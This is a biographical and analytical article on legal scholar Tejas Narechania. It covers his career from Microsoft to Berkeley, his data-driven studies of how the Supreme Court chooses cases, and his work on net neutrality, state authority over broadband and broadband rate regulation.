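# Tejas N. Narechania: legal career, research and path to writing on artificial intelligence

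## Who is Tejas Narechania, and how did he come to teach law at Berkeley?

Tejas N. Narechania is a legal scholar who teaches at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, and helps to direct its technology-law centre, the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. He writes about the institutions of technology law and policy, including telecommunications regulation, platform governance and intellectual property, according to *Tejas Narechania*, a biography on the website of Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre at the University of Colorado. The biography also lists citations of his research by the White House and in the work of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts.

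People who follow AI policy most likely know Narechania from two articles. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), he suggested that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, meaning markets that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could. He then wrote *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* with Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. The two also made their case for regulating the AI market to general readers in the magazine Politico in January 2024, according to Gonzalez (2024) in *New Member Spotlight*. In TalksOnLaw's *Professor Tejas Narechania*, he warns that advanced AI keeps getting more expensive to build and that the market may be impossible to reopen once a few firms control it, so concentration deserves attention now.

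AI is nonetheless a fairly recent part of Narechania's work, and he does not include it among the main interests he lists on the social network Bluesky. The interests he lists there are administrative law, federal courts, intellectual property, and internet and telecommunications regulation.

### From programming to law

Narechania graduated from Berkeley in 2005 with a BS in electrical engineering and computer science and a BA in political science. In Berkeley Law's *Proudly Back In Berkeley* (2016), a profile from the year the law school hired him, he recalls expecting to "become a computer programmer for the rest of my life." Then he took a political science class on the legal and social issues that come with technological change, which led him to add a second major in the subject and think more broadly about where law and technology meet.

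Before law school, Narechania spent three years on the business side of Microsoft, where he helped develop marketing strategies for beta (pre-release) software and build training programmes for high-value clients. There he saw how much antitrust and other legal issues affected the company's operations, which, according to Berkeley Law, turned his general curiosity about law into a decision to apply to law schools. Courts and agencies enforce antitrust law against anticompetitive conduct and mergers, mainly case by case and after the fact.

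The dates make the story plausible. He graduated in 2005 and must have started at Columbia Law School by the autumn of 2008, so he worked at Microsoft between those dates. Microsoft was then operating under a court-supervised settlement of the US government's monopolisation case, and for much of the period it was also fighting a European Commission decision that it had abused its dominant position. An employee with any interest in law would very likely have known about these disputes. But Berkeley Law does not specify which antitrust matters he saw or whether any of them affected his own job, and the account is a recollection from about eight years later.

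Narechania received his JD, the standard American law degree, from Columbia in 2011. *Tejas N. Narechania*, his entry in Justia's directory of lawyers, lists him as a James Kent Scholar, the school's highest annual academic honour, in 2009, 2010 and 2011. Earning the honour in all three years won him the Ruth Bader Ginsburg Prize. He was Executive Notes Editor of the *Columbia Law Review*; "notes" are articles by the review's student members. His own note, on patents that state governments own, won a prize for best essay. He also worked as a research assistant in intellectual property and antitrust, and as an extern (a student who works in a judge's office) at the federal appeals court in New York.

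### A year with Judge Wood

His first job after law school was a clerkship with Judge Diane Wood of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A law clerk is a judge's legal assistant, usually a recent graduate who stays for a year. Clerks read the parties' briefs, research the law, write memoranda to prepare the judge for argument and often draft opinions, which the judge then revises and signs. Each judge works with a small group of clerks. Judge Consuelo Callahan of the Ninth Circuit, on a panel that *Peek Behind the Curtain* describes, called herself and her four clerks a "team".

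Narechania clerked for Wood from 2011 to 2012. Berkeley Law's profile calls her "Chief Judge", her title when the profile appeared, but she did not become chief judge until 2013, according to NYU Law's *Chief Judge Diane P. Wood*.

Wood was an apt choice for a graduate with his interests. She had been a deputy head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1993 until she joined the court in 1995, according to Sunnylands' *Chief Judge Diane P. Wood*, and in an interview with the law firm MoloLamken (2012) she named antitrust as a focus of her earlier academic work. Still, antitrust appeals are a small share of a federal appeals court's cases, and which cases a clerk worked on normally stays private, so the clerkship may not have involved much antitrust work. Narechania later wrote about the judge's character in a December 2020 essay, *Judge Wood and the Human Side of Judging*, which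 is listed in Berkeley Center for Law & Technology's *BCLT Faculty*.

### Net neutrality at the FCC

In 2012 he moved to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates American telephone, cable, broadcast and internet networks, as a special counsel. He worked there on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or favour lawful traffic. Without such a rule, a cable company that sells both internet access and television could slow down a streaming service to protect its own channels from competition, and customers with no other provider could do little about it.

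Under the older law of common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies must serve all customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Net neutrality applies much the same duty of non-discrimination to internet traffic, though it does not by itself set the price of a connection.

Price control has a separate justification, and it is the one that matters most for Narechania's later work. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly if

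C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2) whenever Q = Q1 + Q2,

with Q1 and Q2 both greater than zero. However two firms divide the output between them, one firm could produce all of it for less.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, running a cable past every home costs $5 million, however many subscribe, and each connection adds $200. One company that connects every home spends $5 million on the cable and $2 million on connections, or $700 a home. If two companies each run a cable past every home and connect 5,000 of them, they spend $6 million each, which comes to $1,200 a home. An uneven split costs the same in total, because the second cable still adds $5 million.

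So one network can serve the town at a lower cost. But the company that owns it can charge $1,100 a home for something that costs it $700, because a newcomer that won half the town would have costs of $1,200 a home and could not undercut it. Governments have often responded with rate regulation, which controls the prices, and often the quality, that a firm with market power may offer. In *Discussing Broadband Rate Regulation with Professor Tejas Narechania* (2023), a Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast interview, Narechania explains that American lawmakers thought of the copper-wire telephone network as a natural monopoly. Only one service ran over it, so they treated telephone service as a monopoly too and regulated its price and quality.

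Common carriage and natural monopoly often occur together, as they did in the telephone business, but neither implies the other. For example, an airline can be a common carrier on a route with five competitors.

Accounts of what Narechania did at the FCC differ slightly. According to Columbia Law School's *Tejas Narechania '11 Awarded U.S. Supreme Court Clerkship* (2014), he "held primary responsibility for matters relating to the commission's net neutrality rules" from 2012 to 2013. According to Berkeley Law's profile, published two years later, he helped develop such rules.

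The dates fit Columbia's wording better. The FCC adopted its main rules in December 2010, when he was in his last year of law school. It proposed their replacements in 2014 and adopted them in 2015, when he was back at Columbia as a research fellow. While he was at the agency, the 2010 rules were in force and Verizon was challenging them in a federal appeals court. The court struck down their core in January 2014 because they treated internet providers as common carriers, although the FCC had not classified them that way. A lawyer in charge of "matters relating to" the rules at that time would have been working on existing rules. He may also have done some early thinking about what should replace them, which would make Berkeley's phrase loose but not wrong. Columbia does not list the matters, so it is unknown how much of his time he spent on the lawsuit, on complaints or on advice inside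 the agency.

He did have some part in the later rules from outside the agency. The FCC cited one of his papers in its proposed rulemaking on net neutrality, and he told Berkeley Law that being cited was "exhilarating and gratifying."

### Columbia again, then the Supreme Court

From 2013 to July 2015, Narechania was a research fellow in Columbia's Julius Silver Program in Law, Science, and Technology, where he focused on patent and telecommunications law. Such fellowships give aspiring professors time to publish before law schools consider them. His author page on the legal commentary site Take Care lists four papers from 2014 and 2015: two on the internet, one of them with Tim Wu, the Columbia professor who coined the term "network neutrality", and two on patents and the courts, one with Bert Huang.

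In August 2014 Columbia announced that Narechania would clerk for Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court in the term starting in October 2015. He started unusually late, four years after his degree, having already worked in an appeals court, a regulatory agency and a university. He told Berkeley Law that "walking into the Supreme Court every day, knowing that's where I get to work," was a weighty responsibility and a thrill.

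Besides the usual work of a law clerk, a Supreme Court clerk spends much of the year helping the justices choose which cases to hear. Most losing parties have no right to a hearing there and must petition for certiorari, the order by which the Court agrees to hear a case it is free to refuse. Several thousand petitions arrive each term, the Court grants fewer than a hundred, and a grant takes the votes of four of the nine justices. Clerks read the petitions first, summarise each one in a memorandum and recommend whether to take the case. Most justices share these memoranda among their chambers to spread the work. Narechania had written about how courts set priorities before he clerked there, and he returned to certiorari as a scholar soon after he left.

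### Berkeley

Berkeley Law recruited him while he was still at the Court. The faculty appointments committee unanimously recommended him for a tenure-track position, and he arrived in July 2016, eleven years after he had left Berkeley as an undergraduate. He was to teach property to first-year students and a seminar related to intellectual property in his first year, and a course on telecommunications law in his second.

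He joined as an assistant professor. By 2021 he was the Robert and Nanci Corson Assistant Professor, according to Berkeley Law (2021), and the host of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast introduced him by that title in the interview on 10 November 2022. A draft article of October 2023 and Gonzalez's profile of February 2024 both call him "Professor of Law". Berkeley most likely promoted him between November 2022 and October 2023. July 2023 is the best guess, because University of California promotions normally take effect on 1 July. But biographical notes can be out of date, as Justia's is in still listing him as an assistant professor, and if the podcast host was reading from an old one, the promotion could have come earlier.

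When he was hired, Narechania called the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology "a huge draw". It began in 1995 with a focus on intellectual property, and TalksOnLaw's *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly* lists privacy, cybersecurity, biotechnology, telecommunications regulation and AI among the centre's current subjects. The centre is part of the law school, and its *2019-2020 Annual Bulletin* describes its work as teaching, research, convening and student activities.

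Narechania has been a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology since he came to Berkeley. He shares the title with a good part of the school's technology faculty. The *BCLT Faculty* section of the centre's 2022–23 bulletin counts 18 full-time law professors as directors, including the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and the patent scholar Robert Merges. The post is therefore better evidence of who his colleagues are than of any power to set the centre's direction.

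Some of his later publications reflect his engineering training. Berkeley Law (2024) lists nine pieces by him among recent faculty work. Three of them, co-written with computer scientists, appeared in computer-networking publications. The others range from the AI article with Sitaraman to an essay on Alexander Hamilton's copyright and the election of 1800.

None of his published biographies mentions a job at a law firm. Justia, which gives the fullest list of posts, goes from Wood's chambers to the FCC, Columbia, Breyer's chambers and Berkeley. It marks him as not currently practising law, although it records his membership of the bars of Illinois, the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court. Such lists tend to leave out short jobs, such as law students' summer placements, so he could have worked briefly in private practice, but there is little room for a long spell there. Since leaving the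 FCC, he has engaged with policy largely through writing, including comments he files when federal agencies ask for the public's views. "I'm an academic first and foremost," he told Gonzalez, adding that he wants the academic work to make a difference.

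## What has he found about the Supreme Court and patents?

Narechania came to study how the Supreme Court chooses its cases partly through his work on patents. His prize-winning 2010 student note, *An Offensive Weapon?*, dealt with an imbalance involving state-owned patents. A state university can sue a company for infringing its patent, but a company usually cannot sue a state for damages for doing the same, because sovereign immunity protects states from many lawsuits they have not agreed to. Congress tried to remove that protection in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court held in the 1999 *Florida Prepaid* cases that Congress had no power to do so. The note used data to examine whether states turn their immunity into a "sword" when they enforce their own patents.

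*Patent Conflicts* (2015) also concerns who controls patent policy. It examines what agencies other than the Patent Office do when patents interfere with their own rules. Narechania found that these agencies tend to do nothing or ask someone else for help, and seldom regulate the problem themselves.

### Why the Court takes patent cases

Most federal appeals go to regional courts, which sometimes disagree about what federal law means. Such a disagreement, called a circuit split, is the best single predictor that the Supreme Court will take a case. Patent appeals once went to the regional courts too. The resulting splits encouraged litigants to shop for a favorable court, and the Supreme Court did little about them. In *Which Splits?* (2025), a study of how the Court chooses among circuit splits, Narechania finds that patent disputes were prominent in the late 1920s and then dropped away in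 the 1930s. In 1982 Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and sent nearly all patent appeals there.

A single court, the Federal Circuit, hears patent appeals, so there is almost never a circuit split for the Supreme Court to resolve. Yet the Supreme Court has taken more interest in patents since John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. To explain why, Narechania read the petitions asking the Court to hear patent cases for *Certiorari, Universality, and a Patent Puzzle* (2018). He concluded that the Court looks for splits between fields of law, where the Federal Circuit has a special rule for patents and other courts apply a general one. For example, the Federal Circuit used to order infringers to stop almost as a matter of course. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court told it to use the same test for such orders that courts use in other fields.

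The theory works best for procedure and remedies, which patent law shares with other fields. It explains less about questions specific to patents, such as whether a human gene is an invention, which the Court decided in 2013. Narechania later added another partial cause, the America Invents Act of 2011. The Court has had to interpret the wording of this large reform, but the Act cannot explain *eBay*, which was decided five years before it passed.

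### How he turns opinions into data

The Court returned to sovereign immunity in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). A videographer had filmed the salvage of the pirate Blackbeard's ship and sued North Carolina for infringing his copyright. There was no circuit split, and *Florida Prepaid* had nearly settled the question. Narechania was among those who expected the Court to refuse the case. The Court explained in its opinion that it took the case because the appeals court had held a federal statute invalid.

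*Certiorari in Important Cases* (2022) draws on sentences like that one. Under Rule 10, the Court may take cases to resolve conflicts or to settle an "important question of federal law", and scholars have long complained that "important" could mean anything. Narechania gathered the Court's brief explanations for taking cases, which were scattered through its opinions, and looked for patterns.

He began with a catalogue of decisions that Washington University in St. Louis maintains. He took the certiorari cases from terms that opened between 1925, when Congress gave the Court wide control of its docket, and 2018, leaving out those the catalogue attributes to a conflict between courts. That left 7,169 cases. The Court had given some other reason for review in 2,850 of them, and the catalogue recorded no reason for the other 4,319. He then extracted every paragraph containing the word "certiorari",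 which appeared in about nine in ten of the opinions. He built a dictionary of 136 entries from the most common useful words in those paragraphs, grouping close relatives such as "attorney" and "counsel". He chose the entries by hand and had law students check his choices.

Each entry gets two marks for a given period. One reflects the number of cases, n, in which it appears. The other reflects its average distance in words, d, from key words such as "certiorari" and "question". Both run from 0 to 1, and the final score combines them:

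F = (n_max − n) / (n_max − n_min)

P = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

Score = √(F² + P²)

A low score means a close association with the decision to grant review. *Which Splits?* uses the same method and gives the figures needed to work through an example from the Roberts years. Words about habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners challenge their detention, appear in 16 cases. The most frequent entry appears in 109 cases and the least frequent in one, so F is 93/108, or 0.861. The habeas words are on average 14.1 words from a key word, in a range from 1 to 56.5, so P is 13.1/55.5, or 0.236. The score is about 0.89.

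Narechania then compares scores between periods, usually the tenures of chief justices, and reads the opinions behind the changes, because the scores alone can mislead. For example, "equal protection" gained importance under Chief Justice William Rehnquist. In the opinions behind that rise, the justices clarified, and apparently narrowed, a 1986 ruling against racial bias in jury selection. The higher score could be misread as a sign that the Court was eager to fight discrimination.

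### What moves the docket

The three lowest scores in the dictionary over the whole period are for statutes (0.334), the states (0.406) and the Constitution (0.530). The changes over time are more informative. Bankruptcy moved from 0.901 in the late 1920s to 0.777 under Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, whose tenure covered most of the Great Depression, and then moved back toward its earlier level. Labour cases rose in the same years, after Congress passed new labour laws. Sentencing cases rose under Rehnquist, after new federal sentencing guidelines.

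These links are believable, but they do not show that the justices became more interested in bankruptcy. A depression produces more bankruptcies, and so more petitions about them. We would need to know what share of bankruptcy petitions the Court granted to separate the justices' interest from the number of petitions they received. Narechania accepts that he cannot compare grants with refusals, because the Court hardly ever explains a refusal.

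He also argues that individual appointments shape the docket. His most striking example is Earl Warren, who had spent 22 years in law enforcement before he became chief justice in 1953. Cases about criminal confessions rose sharply in importance as soon as he arrived, the largest shift for any entry between successive chief justices. To test the idea more broadly, Narechania measured how much the scores changed from year to year.

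| Average yearly change in scores | 1925–1988 | 1989–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Years with the same justices | 0.174 | 0.178 |
| Years with a change of justices | 0.126 | 0.206 |

Since Congress removed nearly all of the Court's compulsory caseload in 1988, the docket has changed more in years when the Court's membership changed than in other years. Before 1988, it changed less in such years. But the recent gap is small and rests on only ten new justices. The Court also usually agrees to hear a case months before deciding it, so part of the docket in a justice's first term was settled before he or she arrived. Narechania acknowledges that the public scrutiny around a confirmation, rather than the new justice, might change the Court's behaviour. Appointments probably matter, since it takes only four votes to hear a case, but these averages are weak evidence of how much.

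His finding about precedent is better supported. Under Chief Justice Roberts, language about overruling earlier decisions became more closely associated with grants of review than under any other chief justice since 1925. Circuit splits cannot explain this, because lower courts cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The Court also often writes in its opinions that it took a case to decide whether to overrule a named decision.

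In *Certiorari in the Roberts Court* (2023), Narechania added 123 cases from the 2019, 2020 and 2021 terms. He again found an interest in precedent, and property rights and money damages became significant subjects too. Property scored 0.887, just inside the cut-off. The new cases changed some scores considerably, with the Roberts Court score for words about corporations rising from 0.564 to 0.744. Because so few cases can shift the ranking this much, it is better for finding subjects to read about than for measuring the Court's exact priorities.

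### The steadier half of the docket

About half of the Court's cases involve a split. *Which Splits?* starts from 6,673 cases up to the term that ended in 2022, but calculates its scores from the 2,341 with paragraphs that mention a conflict. In those cases, statutes rank in the top three under every chief justice. The Constitution never reaches the top five, though it consistently ranks third in the recent "important question" cases.

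Congress therefore has considerable indirect influence over this part of the docket. When it passes a broad law, appeals courts disagree about what the law means, and the Supreme Court takes up the disagreement. The subject then tends to stay on the docket because each ruling raises new questions. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), for example, the Court read the time limit for pay-discrimination claims strictly. Congress overrode that ruling in 2009, and a later case, *Green v. Brennan*, raised the question of how far the override reached. The Court has also kept hearing tax cases for decades, although several justices find them dull.

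New justices make little difference to the Supreme Court's docket of splits, the cases it takes to resolve disagreements among lower courts. That docket has become steadier as the Court has gained more freedom to choose its cases. Narechania takes this as a sign that the Court is working as intended, and he bases his proposed reforms on it.

### Can the Court's own explanations be trusted?

All three studies depend on the Court's stated reasons for hearing a case, which are brief, often a single sentence. The justice who writes them speaks for the majority that decided the case, which may not include the four who voted to hear it. The explanation could also leave out the real motive.

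Narechania's main answer is that one sentence proves little, but thousands of them over nearly a century can reveal a trend. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for something the justices consistently leave out. If they never admit to taking a case because they dislike the lower court's result, reading more paragraphs won't reveal that motive.

His second answer is that justices and lawyers take these passages seriously. Lawyers quote them in petitions, and justices argue over them. His best example is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. The majority wrote that it had agreed to decide whether all bans on elective abortion before viability are unconstitutional, and that the parties' arguments left it to either reaffirm or overrule *Roe v. Wade*. Roberts replied that the question did not require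 overruling *Roe*, and that Mississippi had changed its position after the Court took the case. The exchange shows that the justices cared about the wording, but also that the official account of a grant can be disputed. Narechania strongly suspects that every justice knew *Roe* was at stake when they voted on the petition, but he concedes that he cannot prove it.

The method therefore supports claims about the subjects of cases much better than claims about the justices' motives. A paragraph that mentions a request to overrule a precedent is good evidence that the request was before the Court, but it is not enough to show what the justices hoped to do with it.

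### Two reforms and a rival

Narechania wants the Court to develop a "common law of certiorari". Common law is law that judges build case by case, following and refining earlier decisions. The Court would explain in its opinions why a case deserved review, cite its earlier explanations and treat them as binding to a degree. In *Iancu v. Brunetti*, the Court called it "usual" to review a ruling that strikes down a federal statute, but when it applied the same standard a year later in *Allen*, it did not cite *Brunetti*. In neither opinion did it explain why it has turned away other cases of this kind. Fuller explanations would help litigants decide whether an expensive petition is worth filing. The Court could adopt this practice at any time, but nothing would force it to, and a justice who values discretion has little reason to agree.

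Federal appeals courts can already certify a legal question, or send it to the Supreme Court for an answer, but the Court has treated answering as optional. Narechania's other reform is a draft amendment that would require the Court to answer when a majority of an appeals court's active judges certify a question of statutory law on which the circuits disagree. He points to a split over state alcohol rules that had lasted 32 years. Four judges of the appeals court in New York complained about the split when their colleagues declined to rehear the case, and he imagines that two more might have joined them in certifying the question.

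Narechania expects certified cases to resolve old splits and to "crowd out" some of the constitutional cases that make the Court look political. The first effect is likely, but the second is doubtful. The Court now decides only about 60 cases a year, fewer than half as many as in the 1980s, so it could answer a dozen certified questions and still hear every constitutional case it wanted. Statutory cases can also be contentious, as *Ledbetter* showed. Narechania considers the risk that appeals judges would create splits on purpose to force review. He replies that they can already do this to attract the Court's attention, which is fair, but his amendment would guarantee that they got review.

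Another option is to publish the justices' votes on each petition. Narechania cites a 2011 article by the law professor Kathryn Watts, which pointed out that the Court does not routinely disclose these votes and argued for more openness. Published votes would cover the thousands of refusals each year, most of which a common law built from the Court's opinions would leave unexplained. They would also allow a direct test of Narechania's claim about appointments by showing whether a new justice supplied the fourth vote. Reasons would be more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to file a petition. A justice may vote against hearing a case because she expects her side to lose, and the vote alone would not reveal that.

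## What did his work on internet service find, and what does he propose?

Narechania began publishing on broadband soon after leaving the FCC, and his first papers addressed a problem left by the January 2014 court decision. The FCC could not impose common-carrier duties on internet providers while it classified broadband as an "information service". It could solve this by reclassifying broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act, the part written for telephone companies, but the industry strongly opposed that.

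In "Sender Side Transmission Rules for the Internet" (2014), Narechania and Tim Wu suggested reclassifying only half of internet service. When someone opens a web page, their computer sends a request and the website sends data back. Narechania and Wu would have put the response under Title II and kept the request's existing classification. The statute defines telecommunications as transmitting information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, without changing it. A film sent to someone who requested it fits that definition well, and it is also the kind of traffic a provider might want to slow down or charge for.

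The FCC cited this work in its rulemaking. *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2014) describes a proposal by Columbia academics and cites a letter that Wu and Narechania had filed that April, including pages of its attachment. The FCC did not give the attachment's title, but the attachment makes the same argument as the article, so it was almost certainly a draft of the article. The agency asked for comments on the idea without endorsing it.

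The group Free Press (2014), which also wanted strong net neutrality rules, gave one of the harshest replies, calling all the sender-side plans "fatally flawed". A carrier must offer a telecommunications service "directly to the public" for a fee, but most websites have no direct connection to a viewer's internet provider. By the plans' logic, Free Press wrote, everyone in the world with a telephone number would be a customer of every American phone company.

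Free Press aimed most of its detailed criticism at a similar plan from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Wu and Narechania could have replied that under their plan the subscriber chooses the endpoints and pays the provider. But if a subscriber is buying transmission in one direction, it is hard to see why the request going the other way isn't transmission too. That reasoning supports reclassifying the whole service, as the FCC did in 2015.

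### The case for state regulation

The 2014 court decision also accepted the FCC's claim that section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 gives it authority to regulate. The section directs the FCC and state utility commissions to encourage the spread of broadband. Narechania (2015), in *Federal and State Authority for Broadband Regulation*, argued that section 706 suited an experimental approach, in which states test rules and the FCC extends the successful ones nationwide.

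*Internet Federalism* (2021), which Narechania wrote with his Berkeley colleague Erik Stallman, made a broader case for state power. Narechania and Stallman argued that the internet consists of wires, towers and conduits in particular places, and that states have regulated much of this equipment for decades. They were answering scholars who say that states have little power over broadband because internet traffic crosses state lines.

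Their main example is the telephone wiring inside buildings. In 1986 the FCC deregulated its installation and maintenance and told the states they could not regulate it either. Alabama and Michigan worried that nobody would maintain the wiring in some rural areas. The states won part of their case in 1989. The appeals court noted that the wires carried local calls as well as interstate ones and refused to give the FCC "unchecked authority to force state deregulation" of anything the agency chose to deregulate.

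The comparison works best for rules about local prices and service. It is weaker for net neutrality, since a provider may find it impractical to handle the same traffic differently on each side of a state border. Courts have still mostly moved in the direction Narechania and Stallman favour. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also tried to block state versions. A court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the block, according to *Net Neutrality and the Future of State Broadband Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge in the federal appeals court for the western states.

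### Net neutrality today

No federal net neutrality rule is now in force. The FCC restored its rules in 2024 with *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet*, which again put broadband under Title II. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the order down. It held that broadband is an information service under the statute, and it didn't defer to the FCC's reading because the Supreme Court had ended such deference in 2024. A future FCC therefore can't easily restore the rules by reinterpreting the statute, and new legislation is the surest way to bring them back. Free Press and other groups unsuccessfully asked the full court to rehear the case, then decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

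New York requires internet providers to offer low-income households plans at $15 and $20 a month, and the law took effect in January 2025, according to the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank that opposes it. The Trump administration has threatened to withhold federal broadband grants from states that enforce net neutrality or price laws. In a Bluesky post, Narechania called this "unconstitutional coercion" and cited *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Congress from threatening to withhold states' existing Medicaid funds if they did not expand the programme. The comparison is open to challenge because Medicaid money made up a large part of state budgets and the broadband grants are much smaller. He also pointed out that the federal government has no authority of its own to regulate broadband service, which makes its demand that states give up theirs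 odder.

### When each service had its own wire

In *Convergence and a Case for Broadband Rate Regulation*, Narechania (2022) turned from who may regulate to what regulators should regulate. Older American communications law has separate rules for telephone, cable television and broadcasting. Each service once had its own physical network: copper wire for telephone, coaxial cable for cable television, and radio spectrum for broadcasting. Congress could so regulate each network and its service together, as it did with the telephone.

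The internet broke that link, so a cable company's line now carries phone calls, a telephone company's line carries television, and either can carry a service from a company that owns no lines. Narechania therefore separates the transmission layer (the physical network) from the application layer (the services that run over it). A household may have a dozen video services to choose from but only one company that can deliver them.

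The case of DirecTV Now shows how the old law fails. Under the Cable Act of 1992, regulators could control a cable company's basic television rates unless it faced "effective competition". A company that meets any one of four tests counts as facing it. One test is met if a local telephone company offers a comparable television service in the same area. The drafters had in mind a phone company that upgraded its own network to carry television, which would give customers a second wire as well as a second set of channels.

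AT&T, a telephone company, bought the satellite broadcaster DirecTV and launched DirecTV Now, a streaming service that worked over any fast internet connection. In September 2018 Charter, a cable company, asked the FCC to count DirecTV Now as competition in 32 Massachusetts communities and on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. DirecTV Now could count because a phone company owned it, while Netflix and Hulu did not count under any of the four tests.

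The FCC agreed with Charter in October 2019. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, thought it implausible that cable lacked competition when viewers had so many streaming services, according to the trade outlet Next TV. Massachusetts challenged the decision in court, where the FCC argued that DirecTV did not have to use its own facilities to meet the test. The appeals court in Boston upheld the FCC's decision in December 2020, in an opinion by Judge Patti Saris.

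Narechania examined places where the FCC had deregulated on this basis and found that the cable company was, in effect, the only real choice for broadband. A Charter customer who dropped cable television for DirecTV Now still had to pay Charter for the internet connection, and Charter could raise the price of that connection to make up for lost television revenue. The case is better evidence of a gap in the law than of a mistake by the FCC, which may well have read the statute correctly. The cable rules had never covered broadband prices, so deregulation took no protection away from broadband customers.

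### What a monopoly costs the customer

Narechania then asked whether broadband monopolists charge more. Earlier studies had often compared monopolies in some parts of the country with competitive markets in others. A provider can object that such prices differ because stringing cable across rural Wyoming costs more than wiring part of New York. Narechania instead compared places a few minutes' drive apart, in the same town or in neighbouring ones. In some cases, the two ends of one straight road had different levels of competition.

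He found that customers of monopoly providers, about 20% of the American population, pay substantially more for worse service. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal interview gives the example of an AT&T plan that cost $45 a month in the first year and $55 after that.

| The same AT&T plan | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Average download speed | 15 Mbps | 50 Mbps |
| Monthly price per Mbps, first year | $3.00 | $0.90 |
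| Monthly price per Mbps, later years | $3.67 | $1.10 |

Customers without a competing provider paid more than three times as much for each unit of speed, and their download speeds fell short of the 25 megabits per second (Mbps) that the FCC then required for a service to count as broadband.

Comparing neighbouring towns controls for much of the difference in construction costs, but it does not explain why a rival built in one town and not in the next. If the first town is richer, income could account for some of the gap. Narechania did not say in the interview how many addresses or towns the AT&T figures cover, so they are best read as an illustration of the pattern.

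Narechania later worked on a much broader study with computer scientists including Udit Paul, Arpit Gupta and Elizabeth Belding. "Decoding the Divide" (2023) was presented at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. The team built software that enters a street address on a provider's website, as a customer would, and records the speeds and prices on offer. They collected plans from seven large providers for more than 837,000 addresses in 30 cities and compared them by "carriage value", the number of Mbps a customer gets for a dollar. The AT&T plan offered about 0.27 Mbps per dollar without competition and 0.91 with it.

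Carriage value varied by as much as 600% within a single city. Cable companies offered up to 30% more carriage value where they competed with a fibre network, which supports Narechania's claim about competition, though the gap is much smaller than in the AT&T example. The researchers also found that fibre tends to go to neighbourhoods with higher incomes. This makes unequal access look worse, but it also means that some of the 30% may reflect differences between neighbourhoods rather than the effect of competition.

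### Regulate the price until a rival arrives

Narechania's proposal borrows from the cable law. Regulators would control the price and quality of broadband only where a carrier faces no effective competition on the transmission layer, and they would lose that power once a competitor arrived. The rule would apply whether the monopolist used cable or fibre.

Traditional rate regulation sets prices by adding a permitted profit to a company's costs, so the company can exploit knowing those costs better than the regulator does. Narechania would instead use prices in competitive markets as a benchmark. In the AT&T example, a regulator could see that $55 buys 50 Mbps in one area and ask why it buys only 15 Mbps in another nearby. The regulator would avoid an argument over AT&T's accounts, but the benchmark has to come from an area with similar costs, which is also why his price study had to compare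 neighbours. A remote county may have no competitive market nearby to use as a benchmark.

The usual objection to rate regulation is that it discourages investment. Narechania answers that the rules would not apply to a company investing in a competitive market, or to one entering a monopoly market, since its arrival would end the regulation. They would affect a company considering building the first network in an unserved area, where he would use subsidies. He leaves out the monopolist's decision to upgrade its own network, which matters a great deal in the AT&T example because the slow speeds probably came from old copper lines. A regulator can make AT&T charge less for a slow line, but a faster line requires new construction, and a low price cap could make building it less attractive.

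Price caps may lead some providers to withdraw service. AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in New York when the state's price law took effect. But unlike the caps Narechania proposes, New York's apply even where providers have plenty of competition.

His evidence that regulation can work comes from subsidised networks. When the FCC pays a company to build in an unserved area, it requires reasonable prices and quality in return. Narechania found that these regulated monopolists gave customers better value than unregulated ones, but worse value than companies facing competition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Quack Attack*, a critique of rate regulation, also treats subsidy conditions as price control in practice, and warns that the costs and risks of such control remain. The subsidy also complicates the comparison because it pays for part of the network.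 A company under the same conditions might offer less without the money.

Narechania and the computer scientists tested one of these programmes in *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access* (2024), their second SIGCOMM paper. The fund paid telephone companies to bring broadband to underserved, mostly rural places. The companies had told regulators which addresses they served, and the researchers used their software to look up about 687,000 of them in 15 states.

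They found service at only 55% of the addresses, after weighting by the number of subsidised addresses in each area. In the worst state, only 18% had service. Only 33% had service with an advertised speed above the required 10 Mbps, so about four in ten of the addresses with service fell short. Frontier advertised plans of 500 to 5,000 Mbps to subsidised addresses in 12 of the states, but some of its plans guaranteed no minimum speed.

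In some census blocks, subsidised addresses got faster service than neighbours who depended on an unregulated monopolist. The study therefore supports Narechania's earlier finding in places where companies provided the service they were subsidised to offer, but it also shows that they often did not. The FCC had relied largely on the companies' own reports. His proposal would need independent checks of what customers can buy, and the software he helped to develop is one way to make them.

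### Does broadband still need it?

Narechania had a draft of *Convergence and a Case for Broadband Rate Regulation* by March 2021, and the market has changed since. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Broadband Convergence Is Creating More Competition* (2025) that rate regulation was meant for an era of monopolies that has ended. Fibre, cable, 5G home internet and low-orbit satellites can now all support what most people do online. ITIF points to customers switching providers, widespread promotions and profit margins that look competitive.

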